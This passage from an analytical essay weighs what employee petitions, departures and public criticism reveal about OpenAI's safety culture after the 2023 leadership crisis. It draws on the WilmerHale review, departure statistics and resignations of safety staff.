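A signature on "Pacing the Frontier" is probably stronger evidence of the signer's views than a signature on the 2023 letter. Suppose an employee who agreed with the petition had a 20% chance of signing, and one who disagreed had a 1% chance. Each signature would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of agreement, compared with an illustrative figure of about 1.2 for the 2023 letter. The Meta signers are the clearest case. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an argument against this kind of approach on the day the petition appeared, according to Huxiu, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition anyway.

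But the petition is much weaker evidence about everyone else. An example uses Trask's figure of 9.8% for Anthropic and the same 1% chance that someone who disagreed would sign.

| Chance that someone who agreed would sign | Share of staff who agreed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 10% | 98% |

The petition could have drawn the same number of signatures whether fewer than one in five employees agreed with it or almost all of them did. The 2023 letter has the opposite weakness, since it is good evidence about the majority but poor evidence about any one signer.

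People who sign a petition also differ from those who don't. They may be more worried about AI, more senior, or more confident of finding another job, and the 394 signers from OpenAI are no more representative of its staff than the critics who leave. But their signatures show that at least several hundred current employees, including the chief scientist, thought the world might need to slow AI development, so the worry is not limited to a few people who fell out with management.

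Even a sincere signature on a petition can be a poor guide to the signer's main complaint about their employer. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, signed the July petition and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she left over the company's existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

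The number of people who signed these statements has little to do with how directly the statements address safety culture. More than a thousand people asked a government to prepare for a slowdown, which they could do whether or not their own managers listened to them. The "Right to Warn" letter was about whether employees can safely speak up, and it had 13 signers, six of them anonymous.

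## What happened at OpenAI after the letter

The signers' later behavior is a rough check on what they meant in 2023. If the letter expressed lasting confidence in Altman and OpenAI, most signers should have stayed, and those who left should mostly have spoken well of the company. If the signers shared an interest only while the crisis lasted, many should have left or become critical after Altman returned and the share sale closed.

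Both predictions are rough, because a signer with doubts might stay for unvested equity, and one who admired Altman might leave to start a company. People who come back after leaving, or who resign and then attack the company in public, reveal more about their opinions than people who quietly stay.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, chose WilmerHale to investigate the firing and supervised the work, according to OpenAI (2023). Between December 2023 and March 2024 the firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses.

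According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the board was not obliged to fire him, but his conduct could still have been bad enough to justify doing so. The summary doesn't settle whether Altman had misled the directors.

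WilmerHale's review supported the signers' complaint about how the board fired Altman. It found that the directors had rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The signers were largely right about the part of the dispute they could see.

The review is much weaker evidence about safety culture. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or security did not motivate the directors' decision to fire Altman, but this does not show whether the products were safe or whether staff could object to a launch. OpenAI reported that many employees cooperated, without giving a number. The firm held dozens of interviews, some of them with directors and advisers, so it can have interviewed only a small part of the staff of 770. It reported to Taylor and Summers, so an employee who feared Altman would have had to trust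 them with her answers while he was running the company again.

*The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the investigation had ended without a written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new board members had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Outsiders therefore have only the summary, which came from a committee deciding whether to endorse Altman's return. Both committee members got their board seats through the deal that brought him back.

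Along with the findings, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. Figures on how many people used it and what the company did about their reports would be better evidence about safety culture than anything in the summary.

### How many signers left

Sherwood News found that 41 of the 702 published signers had left OpenAI in the ten months to September 2024. That is about 7% a year, which is low for almost any employer. The true number of departures was probably somewhat higher, because the data came partly from LinkedIn and some people are slow to update their profiles.

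The low number of departures is evidence against the most cynical reading of the letter, that staff signed only to save the share sale. The sale had closed by mid-February, so anyone who had signed for that reason and otherwise wanted to leave could have left that spring. Few people left, but most still had equity to earn, which gave them a reason to stay. A fair comparison would need another technology company whose staff had similar equity left to earn and whose value was rising as quickly.

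The departures also can't show how many signers remained confident in OpenAI. Suppose signers who did had a 4% chance of leaving within the ten months. If the other signers had a 12% chance, 41 departures would mean that about 23% of all signers lacked lasting confidence. If the others had only a 7% chance, because their equity kept them there, the figure would be about 61%.

Some groups left much faster than others, though the groups in the table overlap. The figure for staff working on the long-term risks of AI is Kokotajlo's estimate, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

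| Group in November 2023 | Size | Had left by August or September 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers on the 702-name copy | 702 | 41 | 6% |
| First 20 names on the letter | 20 | at least 5 | 25% |
| Employees missing from the 702-name copy | 68 | at least 19 | 28% |
| Long-term safety staff | about 30 | about 14 | 47% |

### The most senior signers

Most of the first 20 names on the letter belong to executives and research leaders. By the end of September 2024, Sutskever, Schulman, Murati, Bob McGrew (the chief research officer) and Barret Zoph (a vice president of research) had all left or announced their departures, according to Fortune (2024). Miles Brundage, who led a policy team, followed in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). By August 2026, at least nine of the 20 had left, including Lightcap, whose name is second on the letter,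 after Murati's.

Senior people had many reasons to leave OpenAI besides a loss of confidence in it. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* describes the company closing exploratory projects to concentrate on products that made money. Bill Peebles, another signer, left in April 2026 after leading one of those projects, the video app Sora. More senior people left that summer, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a view that this was a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If that view is right, some of them left because OpenAI had lost confidence in them, so their departures aren't evidence of how they felt about the company.

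Lightcap's farewell message fits the reading that the letter reflected lasting confidence. He wrote that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever", as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. This is only mild evidence, because executives about to start a new venture rarely insult an old employer whose goodwill could help them.

Three signers, Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, left OpenAI and later returned. They had been working at Thinking Machines Lab, the company Murati founded, and went back in January 2026. Their return is more informative than the decisions of colleagues who simply stayed, because they had tried an alternative and were not in the middle of a crisis. But money may also explain it, since new labs like Murati's often cannot match the pay that larger rivals offer (Fortune, 2026). Zoph left OpenAI again after about five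 months.

### Jan Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and given it four years to finish its work. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Leike complained that over "the past years" safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That period includes both the time when 97% of the staff signed the letter and the months after it. If he was right, OpenAI's safety culture was already deteriorating when they signed.

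Leike had led the team that lost out, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his criticism calls for some caution. But another member of the team also complained about resources. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running summary of the news, reports that this person told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often denied the team's requests for computing power, which kept the team from doing its work. This charge is more useful than a general complaint about culture because OpenAI's records would show whether the team got what it had been promised. Most research teams want more computing power than they get, though, so a few refusals would prove little.

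The best published count of departures from the long-term safety staff is Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half had left. Goldman names eight who left besides Sutskever and Leike, and four of them (Schulman, Steven Bills, Todor Markov and Jan Hendrik Kirchner) appear on the 702-name copy of the letter. Some people who worked on safety evidently signed the letter and still left within a year.

Kokotajlo thought people had been "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products. He admitted he could not speak for all of them, and he was a critic of the company. Schulman and Bills both went to Anthropic, where they could have continued similar research, so they had not given up on AI safety. Some remaining members of the disbanded team moved to other teams at OpenAI and continued similar projects.

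Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what it considered fit to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial. Both statements could be true, because a company can welcome internal debate and still discourage people from publishing. Kokotajlo did not say how many papers OpenAI had held back.

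OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, a signer who had become head of safety, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could give safety researchers more influence over how the company builds its models, or it could leave no senior person whose only job is to raise safety objections.

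### Signers who became critics

At least five people who very probably signed the letter have since criticized OpenAI in public, though not all of them about safety.

Suchir Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. Fortune reported that Gretchen Krueger, when she left in May 2024, suggested the company was sowing divisions among its staff. She and Steven Adler, another signer of the 2023 staff letter, later signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring.

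Campbell's name is missing from the copy that circulated with 667 signatures, so she seems to have signed late. That fits her testimony that she signed only to keep OpenAI from breaking up, although the slow Google document could also explain it. When she resigned, she wrote that the workplace culture had shifted since many pivotal people left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. This implies that she had thought better of the culture before. Leike dated the decline earlier, but if Campbell was right, the culture may have been reasonably good when she signed and worsened afterwards.

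David Robinson is the most informative of the five. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, so he had seen the company's safety work up close. A David Robinson is on the published list of signers and the dates fit, but the name is common. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, a method that "guarantees periodic failures". He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants and blamed the rush from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it keeps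 strengthening its safety practices.

Much of Robinson's argument is about strategy rather than culture. An employee could think it reckless to release products and fix them later, and still be free to tell any manager so. But the pressure to launch is also part of the culture, because people who are always short of time are less likely to listen to a colleague's doubts. Robinson stayed for nearly three years after the letter, so his essay is poor evidence of what he thought when he signed it.

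Five critics are less than 1% of the 747 signers. Others may have criticized OpenAI without attracting attention, and many more may have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The non-disparagement clause in OpenAI's exit agreement lasted for life, and according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Most of the signers still worked at OpenAI in September 2024, and current employees rarely criticize their employer by name.

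### Asking employees in private

Departures and public criticism are indirect signs of what employees think. WilmerHale could ask them directly, but OpenAI published no figures on their answers. Employment records do not require anyone to take a public position, but they show only whether people left. None of these sources measures safety culture well.

Anonymous ratings on employer-review sites would remove the pressure to sign a document that colleagues can see. But people choose whether to write a review, and readers usually cannot check who they are. An overall score also mixes pay, hours and prospects with how managers treat staff, so a company with generous pay could get an excellent rating while ignoring its safety researchers.

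A confidential survey could do better if it asked the right people. In November 2023, a random sample of 100 employees would have been enough to estimate the share of staff who trusted Altman to within about nine percentage points. It would have revealed much less about what happens to people who object. If one employee in 20 had ever raised a serious safety concern, the sample would have included about five who knew from experience how the company responded, and the other 95 could only have guessed. A survey of safety culture would therefore need to reach nearly everyone who had raised a concern. Managers could easily recognize individuals in such a small group, so an outside body would have to hold the answers.

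### A much larger company

Even a reliable survey from 2026 would reveal little about the culture in 2023. OpenAI had about 770 employees when the staff signed the letter, 1,700 by September 2024 and about 4,500 by March 2026. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would have made up only 17% of the company by March 2026. After three and a half years there, Robinson counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees".

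A company that grows so fast can lose good habits because most of its staff never learned them. It can also improve, as new people bring experience from industries with stricter safety rules. Either way, people who joined too late to sign the letter largely created the culture that Robinson called broken.

The signers' opinions could also change. Someone who sincerely trusted Altman in November 2023 might have lost that trust six months later, after learning about the exit agreements or watching OpenAI dissolve the Superalignment team. Her resignation would then be evidence about those events, and her signature would still have been an honest statement of what she thought at the time. A later resignation can also reflect earlier doubts. Kokotajlo left five months after the crisis, but told Goldman that he had begun to consider leaving before it.
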